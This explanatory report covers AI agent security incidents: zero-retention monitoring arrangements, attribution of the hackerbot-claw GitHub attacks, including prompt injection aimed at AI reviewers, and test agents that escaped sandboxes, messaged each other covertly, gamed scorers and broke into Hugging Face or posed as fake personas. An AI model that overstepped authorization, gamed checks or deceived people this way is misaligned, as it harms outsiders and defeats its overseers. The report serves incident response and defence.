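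Many businesses have wanted zero data retention, in which the provider checks a request while processing it and then discards the prompt and the answer. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days of retention for Mythos-class models, including Fable, even for customers who had zero retention on its other models. To illustrate why, it gave the example of people who try to get past a model's safeguards by submitting the same request in hundreds of slightly different wordings. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a customer can turn on retention for one workspace and keep zero retention in the others, so Harrow could separate clients who accept storage from those who don't.

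Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed ways to look for patterns in records the customer holds. Anthropic's, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). OpenAI's is Private Safety Processing.

| Arrangement | Where the records stay | Who can read them | Who gets an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
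| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the cloud company | A few approved reviewers, under controlled access | The provider |
| Older zero retention | Nowhere after processing | Nobody | No alerts about patterns across requests |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud storage | The customer and automated safety systems | The customer |
| Private Safety Processing with zero retention | Storage the customer controls | The customer and automated safety systems | The customer; OpenAI learns only the category and severity |

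Anthropic's alerts contain no prompts or responses, so the customer's security team has to look up the underlying records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to staff the alert queue. A bank may already have night staff for this, but Harrow may not. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that zero retention shifts the work of investigation to the customer, and that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some record of earlier activity.

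These arrangements work best when the customer is honest but has a dishonest employee, a stolen key or an agent that has gone beyond its task. They are much weaker when the customer is lying about the purpose. If Harrow were secretly attacking companies that had never hired it, an alert sent only to Harrow would reach only the attacker. A client could reduce this risk by requiring Harrow to share alerts about that client's test, but this wouldn't help companies that don't know Harrow is attacking them.

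OpenAI can use an alert's category and severity to decide whether to restrict a customer. But an alert for password theft could come from a paid red-team exercise, and OpenAI's staff can't read the records to check. The customer can appeal by sharing the records. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges for such systems.

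OpenAI may withdraw zero retention from a particular customer on particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. A customer loses confidentiality because of evidence about that customer, which is fairer to everyone else's clients. But OpenAI has to tell the customer in writing beforehand, so a dishonest customer would know that its later work could be reviewed.

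## Tracing an agent's actions back to whoever is responsible

A model's provider may hold weeks of records about an agent, but the organisation the agent attacks often starts with one odd entry in its own logs. On 27 February 2026, the software company Datadog received an alert about a change that an unfamiliar account called hackerbot-claw had proposed to one of its projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The account's profile described an "autonomous security research agent" and named Claude Opus 4.5 as the model. Datadog's staff could investigate what the account had done to their project, but they couldn't tell from the profile who ran the account or whether the description was true.

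### Five links from an action to a person

To trace an action to whoever is responsible, an investigator has to prove five links, and different parties hold the records for each.

| Link | What the investigator has to show | Useful records | Who usually holds them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | What happened, to which system and when | Server, network and audit logs | The victim and its hosting companies |
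| Software agent | Which program did it | Instruction files, session records, a signed agent identity | Whoever ran the agent |
| Model | Which model chose the steps | Prompts and answers | The model's provider, or the operator if the model ran on the operator's own machine |
| Account | Which accounts the agent used | Logins, payments, identity checks | GitHub, the model's provider, the company that rented out the server |
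| Person or organisation | Who controlled those accounts, and for whom | Contracts, devices, bank records, private messages | The operator, and police who can demand the records |

The victim normally has only the information in the first row. The accounts may also belong to different people, and if the agent ran on a stolen key, the provider's records will lead to the key's owner.

A chain of fairly good inferences can lead to a weak conclusion. If the chain has five links and an investigator is 90% sure of each one, given the ones before it, the probability that the whole chain is right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

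Even a complete chain from an agent's action back to a person doesn't establish what that person wanted. Adamya Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, describes an Australian who asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and removed someone else from a waiting list, which the user had never asked it to do.

### What hackerbot-claw did

Many projects on GitHub run automatic jobs when somebody proposes a change, for example to test it. Some projects had set up these jobs so carelessly that a stranger's code could run with the project's permissions. hackerbot-claw looked for such projects and proposed changes that exploited the mistake. It also planted instructions for the AI agents that some projects use to review changes or sort incoming messages.

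*When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes an attack on Datadog's projects. The attacker's first attempt failed, but a second one 18 minutes later ran code on Datadog's build system and added a harmless change on a separate branch of the project. Datadog's settings kept the attacker away from the main code, and no important secrets were exposed. Two hours later, the attacker's account tried to manipulate an AI agent in another Datadog project into relabelling every open issue. The agent, which ran on Claude, recognised the attempt and ignored it.

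Awesome-go, a list of Go software, fared worse. According to Varun Sharma's *hackerbot-claw* (2026), the attacker's code sent an outside server a token that could be used to change the project. Cohen's *Hackerbot-Claw* (2026) adds that the token would have expired after about an hour and that nobody knows whether the attacker used it before then.

### Three, five or six compromised projects

Published totals differ mainly because sources count different things. Two of the counts below come from BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* and SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise*.

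| Source | Count | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hamsen and colleagues | 9 projects in 6 organisations | Every project where the account proposed a change, opened an issue or commented |
| BoostSecurity | 8 projects | Targets, whatever the result |
| Sharma | 5 of 7 targets | Two confirmed cases of the attacker's code running, two likely ones, and a takeover of the security scanner Trivy |
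| Cohen | 3 of 6 targets | Only cases where the attacker's code definitely ran |
| SC Media | At least 6 projects | Projects described as compromised |

The last count includes an Ambient Code project where the attack failed. Claude was reviewing proposed changes there and refused the attacker's instructions twice. Sharma also gives totals of at least four and at least six elsewhere in the post, without explaining the difference.

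Cohen listed Datadog as unconfirmed, but Datadog's own logs show that the attacker's code ran there. With Cohen's three, that makes four such projects: awesome-go, Trivy, Datadog's scanner and akri, which belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Microsoft's project is probably a fifth. The compromises had very different outcomes. Datadog lost nothing important, while the attacker got a working token from awesome-go.

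### Which of its claims anyone confirmed

According to the profile, the agent was autonomous, ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and did security research.

The evidence for autonomy is mixed. Cohen found that one project copy received its first upload 11 seconds after it was created, and that probes came about a minute apart. This is good evidence of automation, although an ordinary script can work that fast without a language model. Cohen also found signs of a person, since somebody had started jobs by hand 10 times in 69 runs, over four sessions, and the targets looked carefully chosen. Cohen concluded that a human operator was using a language model to carry out the work, and that the "autonomous agent" persona was "partly functional, partly cover story".

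Nobody has published independent evidence for the account's claim about the model, and Cohen and Datadog both treat it as only a claim. BoostSecurity says the attacker used OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, but doesn't explain how it knows. The profile's figure of 47,391 scanned projects is also only a claim.

The account's conduct doesn't fit well with its claim to be doing research. Researchers acting in good faith look for the owner's policy, do no more than they need to prove the flaw, and report it privately. hackerbot-claw demonstrated the flaws in public, where other attackers could copy its methods. It took a working token from awesome-go and tried to get AI reviewers to post false approvals. Neither Sharma nor Hamsen and colleagues describe a private report from the account. The profile asked for cryptocurrency donations to two wallets, but Cohen found that neither had ever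 received any.

Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* says the operator was probably a penetration tester checking how well projects would withstand attack. The harmless change at Datadog is consistent with that. But a tester who takes a live token without permission is still an intruder.

An intrusive technique alone wouldn't show bad faith. Waqas (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* that the startup Hacktron AI compromised OpenAI employees' accounts and reached an internal code repository. Hacktron got further into OpenAI than hackerbot-claw did into Datadog, and it earned a bounty for doing so.

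### The dispute over Trivy

Trivy, which Aqua Security maintains, suffered by far the most damage. Somebody stole a powerful token, deleted years of releases and published a malicious add-on under Aqua's name. Sharma and Cohen both blamed hackerbot-claw at first.

BoostSecurity then found that another account, MegaGame10418, had attacked Trivy about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began. A Trivy maintainer who had examined the audit logs thought the same attacker was probably behind both accounts. But *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), a running record by the security researcher Rami McCarthy, now rates the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy as false. It names MegaGame10418 as the thief and quotes Aqua's post-mortem, which found that hackerbot-claw's behaviour and user agent differed from those in the other events. A user agent is a short label that a program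 sends with its requests, and the program's operator can change it.

Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, points to evidence in the other direction. Aqua's service account, aqua-bot, created branches named with the same two emojis that hackerbot-claw used. Whoever created them controlled aqua-bot and was either hackerbot-claw's operator or someone imitating hackerbot-claw. Sharma's build logs also show that hackerbot-claw's code ran at Trivy. Two intruders may therefore have stolen the same token through the same weakness, which would explain the matching emojis and the different user agents.

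Other reports still conflict. OpenSourceMalware attributes to hackerbot-claw the same change that BoostSecurity traced to MegaGame10418, while Pluto Security distinguishes between the two accounts. Malware Patrol's *Threat Actor Profile* (2026) treats hackerbot-claw as a tool of TeamPCP, a criminal group that investigators blame for a second attack on Trivy in March. An organisation that copied any of these versions into its incident report could accuse the wrong party.

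### False flags

A false flag is evidence an attacker plants to make someone else look responsible. In the March attack on Trivy, the malware contained the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) warns that this could be a false flag, but considers attribution to TeamPCP plausible because the malware and the group's earlier work also shared methods and infrastructure, which are harder to imitate than a name.

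McCarthy's record describes TeamPCP code that mixes Russian folklore with odd English words and singles out both Iranian and Israeli targets. The group's malware stops on computers with Russian settings, but according to the record, this isn't enough to conclude that the group is Russian, because many unrelated criminals include the same check.

Evidence can also mislead without any plan to frame someone. One malicious change at akri carried a real contributor's email address. Cohen thinks the attacker's code most likely picked up the address from settings on the build machine. An investigator who trusted the author line would have suspected an innocent person.

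Investigators should treat the words "security research" and "Claude" on hackerbot-claw's profile with the same caution. They should give more weight to traces that the attacker left unknowingly or would struggle to fake.

### Degrees of confidence

Investigators often describe their confidence as high, moderate or low. High confidence should mean that several independent records agree and no other explanation fits them well. Moderate confidence should mean that one explanation fits best but a plausible rival remains. Low confidence should mean that the evidence is thin or comes mostly from the suspect. An investigator should rate each link separately, as here for hackerbot-claw.

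| Link | Best public evidence | Confidence it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Build logs and Datadog's audit logs | High |
| Software agent | Speed, and text adapted to each target | High for automation, moderate for an AI agent |
| Model | The name on the profile | Low |
| Account | GitHub's record of the account's activity | High for GitHub, none for a model provider's account |
| Person | Working hours that suit the Americas | Low |

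Cohen has only low confidence in the location, because two people in different time zones or one person working odd hours could produce the same pattern.

Researchers can point out a resemblance between attacks without accusing anyone. The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that researchers called a later worm "TeamPCP-style" without claiming that the same people made it. A shared address is somewhat stronger evidence than a similar style. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* describes a GitLab account that logged in from an address that had just been used to control hacked machines. But criminals rent, sell and share servers, and McCarthy considers overlapping infrastructure especially weak evidence in this case because TeamPCP seems to be a loose set of related groups.

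The last step, identifying the person responsible, usually takes personal traces and legal powers. According to SOCRadar, Australian police charged two men in August 2026 after a joint investigation with the FBI, which described them as alleged members of TeamPCP. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) followed one TeamPCP-related alias through its Telegram messages. Videos of what the user said was their cat placed the user in Western Australia, and a source close to the investigation said the user was one of the two men arrested. The charges concern TeamPCP's alleged attacks on open-source software and don't show who ran hackerbot-claw.

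### What makes a log usable as evidence

To trace an agent's actions, investigators first need a complete log. In a Kudelski Security investigation that McCarthy summarises, an intruder scanned 24 storage areas, but the victim had never switched on logging for the files inside them, so investigators had no direct record of which files the intruder had read. Public records also have gaps. Proulx notes that GitHub's public event archive doesn't record when somebody forces an existing version label to point to different code, which is how the attacker poisoned about 75 versions of a Trivy tool in March.

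Investigators need the clocks on different machines to agree so they can put logged events in the right order. At Datadog, the first command ran 17 seconds after the attacker proposed the change. If the build machine's clock had been 30 seconds slow, its log would have put the command 13 seconds before the proposal, and an investigator might have looked for another cause. Outside accounts also differ on how long Datadog took to fix the flaw. Sharma says it took less than 9 hours and Cohen says 12 hours and 37 minutes, while Datadog's own timeline gives about 11 hours.

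Each log entry should also identify the principal who delegated the work. At least 33 automated jobs across Aqua's projects used aqua-bot's token, so an entry under the name "aqua-bot" could have come from any of those jobs or from someone who stole the token. An entry that names the agent, the task and the person who approved it leaves far fewer possibilities.

Finally, the agent must not be able to change the log. In March, the attacker used aqua-bot to delete the discussion where people were coordinating their response to the February attack. The record of the job that built the malicious release disappeared too. An agent's software should send each log entry to a separate system where the agent can't edit or delete it.

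### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each log entry's fingerprint depends on the entry and the fingerprint before it, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint.

Suppose Harrow's gateway records each appointment that agent 7 opens on Linden Clinic's site and gives each entry a fingerprint. Real systems compute fingerprints with functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to work out by hand. In this example, the gateway instead adds the appointment number to the previous entry's fingerprint, multiplies the sum by 37, and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is set to zero.

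| Entry | Appointment | Calculation | Fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9001 | (9001 + 0) × 37 = 333,037 | 037 |
| 2 | 4417 | (4417 + 37) × 37 = 164,798 | 798 |
| 3 | 9002 | (9002 + 798) × 37 = 362,600 | 600 |

Appointment 4417 belongs to a real patient, so the agent shouldn't have opened it. Somebody at Harrow changes the number to 9001, one of the permitted test appointments. Anyone who repeats the calculation for entry 2 now gets 406, which doesn't match the stored 798.

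The forger could replace 798 with 406, but then entry 3's fingerprint should be 096, not 600. If the forger changes that too, the log looks consistent again. The clinic can still catch the change if the gateway sent it the final fingerprint, 600, before anyone altered the log. The chain is therefore most useful when somebody outside Harrow regularly receives the latest fingerprint.

With only 1,000 possible fingerprints, a forger could easily find another appointment number that also gives 798. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, so such a search is hopeless. But no hash function can show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or reveal an action the software never logged.

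The version-tracking software Git uses linked fingerprints of this kind. Each saved version includes the fingerprint of its parent, the version before it. In March, the Trivy attacker created false versions and copied the authors, dates and messages from the originals. Aqua Security found that versions supposedly from 2021 or 2022 had a parent from March 2026, which is impossible. The copies also lacked the GitHub signatures that the originals had. Projects that referred to the tool by its full fingerprint kept getting the code they had chosen, while those that used a version label could receive the malicious code.

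### Why the model's provider may have the answer

hackerbot-claw left long, distinctive messages in Datadog's project at known times. If Claude wrote them, Anthropic's records could contain the same text from shortly before. A match would prove which model the operator used and lead to an account with its own logins and payments. The prompts might also show whether the operator had asked for harmless research or for stolen tokens. No other party is likely to hold evidence on so many of the five links at once.

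In the summer of 2026, the provider, Anthropic, itself released reports about Claude reaching the internet, which Kershaw (2026) describes in *This Week In Security*. Ferreira (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude hacked three real-life companies during security capabilities test*, calls the three companies unwitting targets.

But a provider may keep such records for only 30 days, or not at all for customers with zero-retention agreements. It may also refuse to identify a customer without a legal order, and it has a reputation to protect when its own model did the damage. If the operator ran an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider has records to search.

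An account ban isn't proof of guilt, and it is weaker evidence than the records behind it. From July to December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans and reversed about 1,700 of those bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, so they don't give an error rate for cyber cases.

### The first hours

The victim has to contain the intrusion before it knows who is responsible. Datadog's staff asked which secrets the exposed job could reach, what its token could do, and whether the attacker could replace the project's code. A victim has to answer these questions, block the access, and replace any exposed credentials whether the intruder is an honest researcher or a thief.

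Containment has to cover every credential. Aqua changed its credentials around the end of February but missed some, according to its later investigation, so the attacker kept access and published malicious releases on 19 March, then used Aqua's systems again on 22 March. Proulx first wrote that Aqua never replaced aqua-bot's token, but corrected this after another researcher noticed that scheduled jobs had failed for about a day and a half and then resumed. Early findings often change, so an incident report should mark them as provisional.

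Responders should copy evidence before they clean up or report the account. GitHub banned both hackerbot-claw and MegaGame10418, and their pages disappeared. Hamsen and colleagues could still retrieve hackerbot-claw's activity through GitHub's data service, and BoostSecurity recovered MegaGame10418's code from a mirror of Trivy. Another victim might not find the evidence preserved elsewhere, so it should save the profile, the messages and its own logs, record a fingerprint of each copy, and quickly ask GitHub and the model's provider to preserve their records.

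The next step is to contact whoever the agent claims to be working for, starting inside the organisation. Someone on the security team may have ordered a test, or the account may belong to a member of the organisation's bug bounty programme. If the agent names a company, the responder should find that company's contact details independently and ask whether it approved the work. hackerbot-claw's profile named a model but no person or client to contact. Anthropic, the model's developer, might have been able to identify a customer, but it couldn't have given anyone permission to test Datadog.

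Victims can also start notifying others before attribution is complete. They should tell people whose data or credentials are at risk, and the authorities where the law requires it. On 1 March, Robinson (2026) warned other projects on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, and told them to replace exposed secrets and turn on audit logs. The advisory called the campaign autonomous, which later looked doubtful, but the advice was useful whether or not that was true.

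An honest researcher who is treated as a criminal can face legal fees and lose work and reputation. The organisation may not get the details of the flaw, and other researchers may publish their findings or keep quiet instead of contacting it. If the organisation mistakes a thief for a researcher, the thief gains time. A temporary block needs less evidence than naming a person to the police or the press, because it is easier to reverse. In the meantime, the organisation can tell the operator to stop, keep the evidence, and explain what the agent accessed and where any copied data is now.

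## When the security purpose is real and the agent still attacks outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a security test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. The purpose was real, and OpenAI could have proved it to anyone who asked, but for the first hours after the break-in Hugging Face didn't know that the intruders were part of a test.

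### The assigned task and the break-in

OpenAI gave the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent attacks an assigned program through one specified flaw. The agent proves that the attack worked by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test without the filters that block customers' dangerous cyber requests, to see the most its models could do.

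Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since 198 have never been solved by any model. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they later discussed were among those 198. Agents also got out of their isolated test environment by exploiting flaws in a software service that OpenAI ran there.

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study what the agents did and why. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

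The agents found Hugging Face users' login credentials on the public internet and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models or datasets.

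### How two companies found they had the same incident

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advises that they don't need to stop it. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI discovers that agents have taken administrator-level control of the software service. It makes repairs and resumes cyber tests on 7 July. |
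| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder has reached OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop ExploitGym. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare credentials and connect their investigations. |
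| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public. |

Hugging Face noticed the attack with a system that uses language models to pick real threats out of its daily security alerts. OpenAI noticed only when agents attacked its own infrastructure. Without those attacks, which OpenAI says were not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face, it might have taken the company much longer to learn what its agents had done.

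While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after its systems were broken into. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone could hardly have identified the attacker, since someone who had broken into OpenAI could have left the same trace. The match was convincing because each company had found the same credentials independently.

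### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, narrowed the network access of its research systems, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the research model. It is also extending automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If those staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

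The rule about pausing probably matters more than the faster notice. On 27 June, OpenAI received an alert and responders traced it to the right test, but the test continued. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but an incident OpenAI has already studied is easier to catch than a new one.

### Where the accounts differ

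OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. METR thinks most of them were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without attacking their assigned programs, but they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for using that method. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the agents could have passed without attacking Hugging Face.

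The two explanations overlap. METR had software examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The software detected an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, though METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

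METR's transcripts show that some agents knew the attack was unauthorized, contrary to Fortune's (2026) report in late July that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. One agent noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Of 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

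Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may still be right. METR describes an agent that decided for ethical reasons not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using stolen credentials. Such limits were rare, and METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so.

The accounts also differ on the extent of the damage, apparently because the companies wrote them at different times. Hugging Face reported on 16 July that some internal datasets and several credentials had been accessed, and OpenAI's August report adds the private code. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* quotes OpenAI's first description of the research model as "pre-release", but OpenAI later said it had never intended to release it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison,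 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does.

METR's analysis is the best check on OpenAI's account, but covers only part of it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR to analyse only 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start, but nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. It didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned repairs, so the account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. METR also needed help from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and couldn't rule out that its analysis was misleading.

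### A victim that couldn't prove its purpose

Hugging Face had to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first sent its logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It says that AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days.

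A provider has some reason to be careful with such logs, because an attacker could submit the record of a failed break-in, claim to be its victim, and ask what went wrong. The wording of the request can't show whether that claim is true, just as it couldn't for people claiming to be penetration testers.

Cyber filters also hindered METR when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack, but OpenAI soon gave it access without them. METR was working in OpenAI's offices at OpenAI's invitation, so nobody doubted its purpose, whereas Hugging Face was using ordinary commercial services during an emergency.

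Vetted access can help a victim only if approval arrives in time. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its defensive tier within two days, but OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face in less than 13 hours. An organisation that waits for a break-in to apply may get its answer after the attacker has finished. It would do better to get its identity checked and name its responders beforehand.

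A provider could also have a quicker process for victims it has never dealt with. It could check that the victim controls the domain and call them back, as a testing platform would, and then allow a few days of log analysis but no exploit writing. An attacker who passed both checks would still gain much less from having logs explained than from having an attack written.

Approval wouldn't have solved all of Hugging Face's problems, because its logs also contained credentials it didn't want to send to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, and says it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. A company that hosts AI models can follow this advice more easily than Linden Clinic, which would probably have to rely on a security firm with the necessary machines.

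### Invented identities in a British test

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, agents in a British government test also began to act against outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates advanced models, partly to see whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gives agents open internet access and disables some safety filters.

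Between 25 and 28 July, AISI's agents made 122 attempts at its cyber challenges. In 10 of them, about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* lists 19 such actions, 17 by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents using GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals don't show that Mythos 5 is more prone to such behaviour unless the two models had similar numbers of runs. AISI's blog post, as quoted by Cyber Daily, refers to one challenge, while its technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), refers to two.

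Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. A maintainer may take messages from several apparent strangers as independent opinions, even though one agent could have written them all.

AISI says the attempts failed and that it knows of no real harm. It discovered the activity on 28 July, opened an investigation within an hour and ended the tests. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not expected anything so severe.

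### Anthropic's and Meta's tests

Ferreira described the three companies that Claude hacked during Anthropic's own testing as unwitting targets. That refers to what the companies knew, not to what Claude believed about them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems in testing before release.

It seems unlikely that OpenAI staged the Hugging Face attack to show off its models, since the victim detected and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the companies were staging such incidents for that purpose.

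METR wants AI companies to log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own inquiry. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A count of incidents won't give a rate unless companies also publish how many tests they ran. AISI's figure of 10 in 122 is useful because it includes the total, though it applies only to those challenges, with those safeguards turned off.

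### Lies and mistaken beliefs

In the GTG-1002 campaign, people lied to Claude about whom they worked for. Nobody needed to lie in these tests, because OpenAI's and AISI's staff really were evaluating models. A provider that checked their identity and purpose would have been right to approve them.

Agents can also deceive outsiders when their principals are honest. At Hugging Face, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and described it as temporary diagnostics. AISI's agents used fake identities. METR found that the agents it studied often thought about getting past automated scorers and security checks but rarely about deceiving humans, though METR can't rule out that its software missed stronger examples.

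An agent may instead believe that a real target is part of the exercise. Shepparton News reports that AISI had put its agents through a fictional cybersecurity scenario. An agent in such a scenario might mistake a real maintainer for a character the testers had invented. AISI also hadn't explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. These facts make an honest mistake more plausible, but they don't show that one occurred. Investigators would need to know what the agent wrote about the maintainer before it sent the messages, and whether it had seen signs that the project was real.

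An agent can be wrong about the target and still know that it lacks permission. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face thought part of ExploitGym might run on the company's machines. They were apparently wrong, but METR found no agent that concluded from that belief that the attack was an intended part of the task.

The distinction helps testers choose a remedy. They can reduce mistakes by marking the real targets clearly and requiring the agent to check who owns a system before it acts. Better labels won't stop an agent that recognises a system as off limits and attacks it anyway, as many did at Hugging Face. The maintainer and Hugging Face need the same defences whatever the agent believed.

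### Who is responsible

The case against OpenAI, which ran the test, is first that it picked the tasks, removed the filters and let some agents run for days. If responsibility extends to foreseeable results, as Happe and colleagues argue, it also matters that OpenAI had evidence that something like this could happen. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access. By 5 July, responders knew that agents had taken over a service inside the company.

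OpenAI calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It also says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't understand the significance of the message board when they dealt with the July outage. This account makes deliberate recklessness less likely, but it is a weak defence against a charge of poor organisation, because the company had the warnings even if the right people hadn't connected them. OpenAI concedes that some of those warnings could have led to an earlier response.

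Responsibility is harder to divide when one organisation tests another's model. AISI chose to provide internet access and turn off safeguards, while Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the models that invented identities and contacted strangers. A developer can fairly say it never meant anyone to use the model without its filters. The tester can answer that measuring a model's full abilities requires turning the filters off, and that the developer knew this when it supplied the model. Both arguments have some force, so before the test they should agree on who will watch the agents, who can stop them and who will compensate anyone the agents harm.

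OpenAI's report also shows how training can contribute to such attacks. In some training tasks, the research model earned rewards after probing systems it had no reason to touch, which may have made it more likely to do so again. When one company both develops and tests a model, as OpenAI did, it bears this part of the blame alone.

The attack was easier because users had left credentials exposed online, and because both Hugging Face and the supplier of OpenAI's software service had flaws in their products. They all had good reason to fix these problems, but the problems didn't give anyone permission to exploit them.

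Criminal liability is a separate question because, unlike Hugging Face's losses, it depends on intent or knowledge. Neither the OpenAI report nor the METR report contains evidence that an employee wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have to ask what staff knew when they let the tests continue.

### What permission for a test can cover

OpenAI could authorise attacks on the programs it had set up for the test and on its own network, but not on Hugging Face or the Modal customer whose rented cloud system the agents also took over. Anthropic and OpenAI could let AISI use their models without some of the filters, but that gave AISI no authority over an open-source project. Similarly, AISI's decision to provide internet access let the agents use public websites, but didn't give them permission to attack the people behind those sites.

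In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product Codex. Attempts to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of their earlier rate. The experiments changed the instructions and the software together, so they don't show how much the instructions contributed. If 700 agents had joined an attack under the old conditions, a drop to 1% would still leave seven, and one agent was enough to find the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

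A tester also can't get consent from the owner of every system on the internet, so they have to block the agent from connecting to systems whose owners haven't agreed. If a test needs the open internet, someone has to watch the agents as they work and be able to stop them immediately, and outsiders need a contact they can reach at any hour.

The tester can make arrangements beforehand with the outsiders its agents are most likely to affect. Hugging Face hosted datasets related to the tests, and OpenAI later found that agents had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. Before it restarted the tests in July, OpenAI could have arranged an emergency contact at Hugging Face. It could also have asked for permission to run a limited test on a separate copy of the service, though Hugging Face could have refused.
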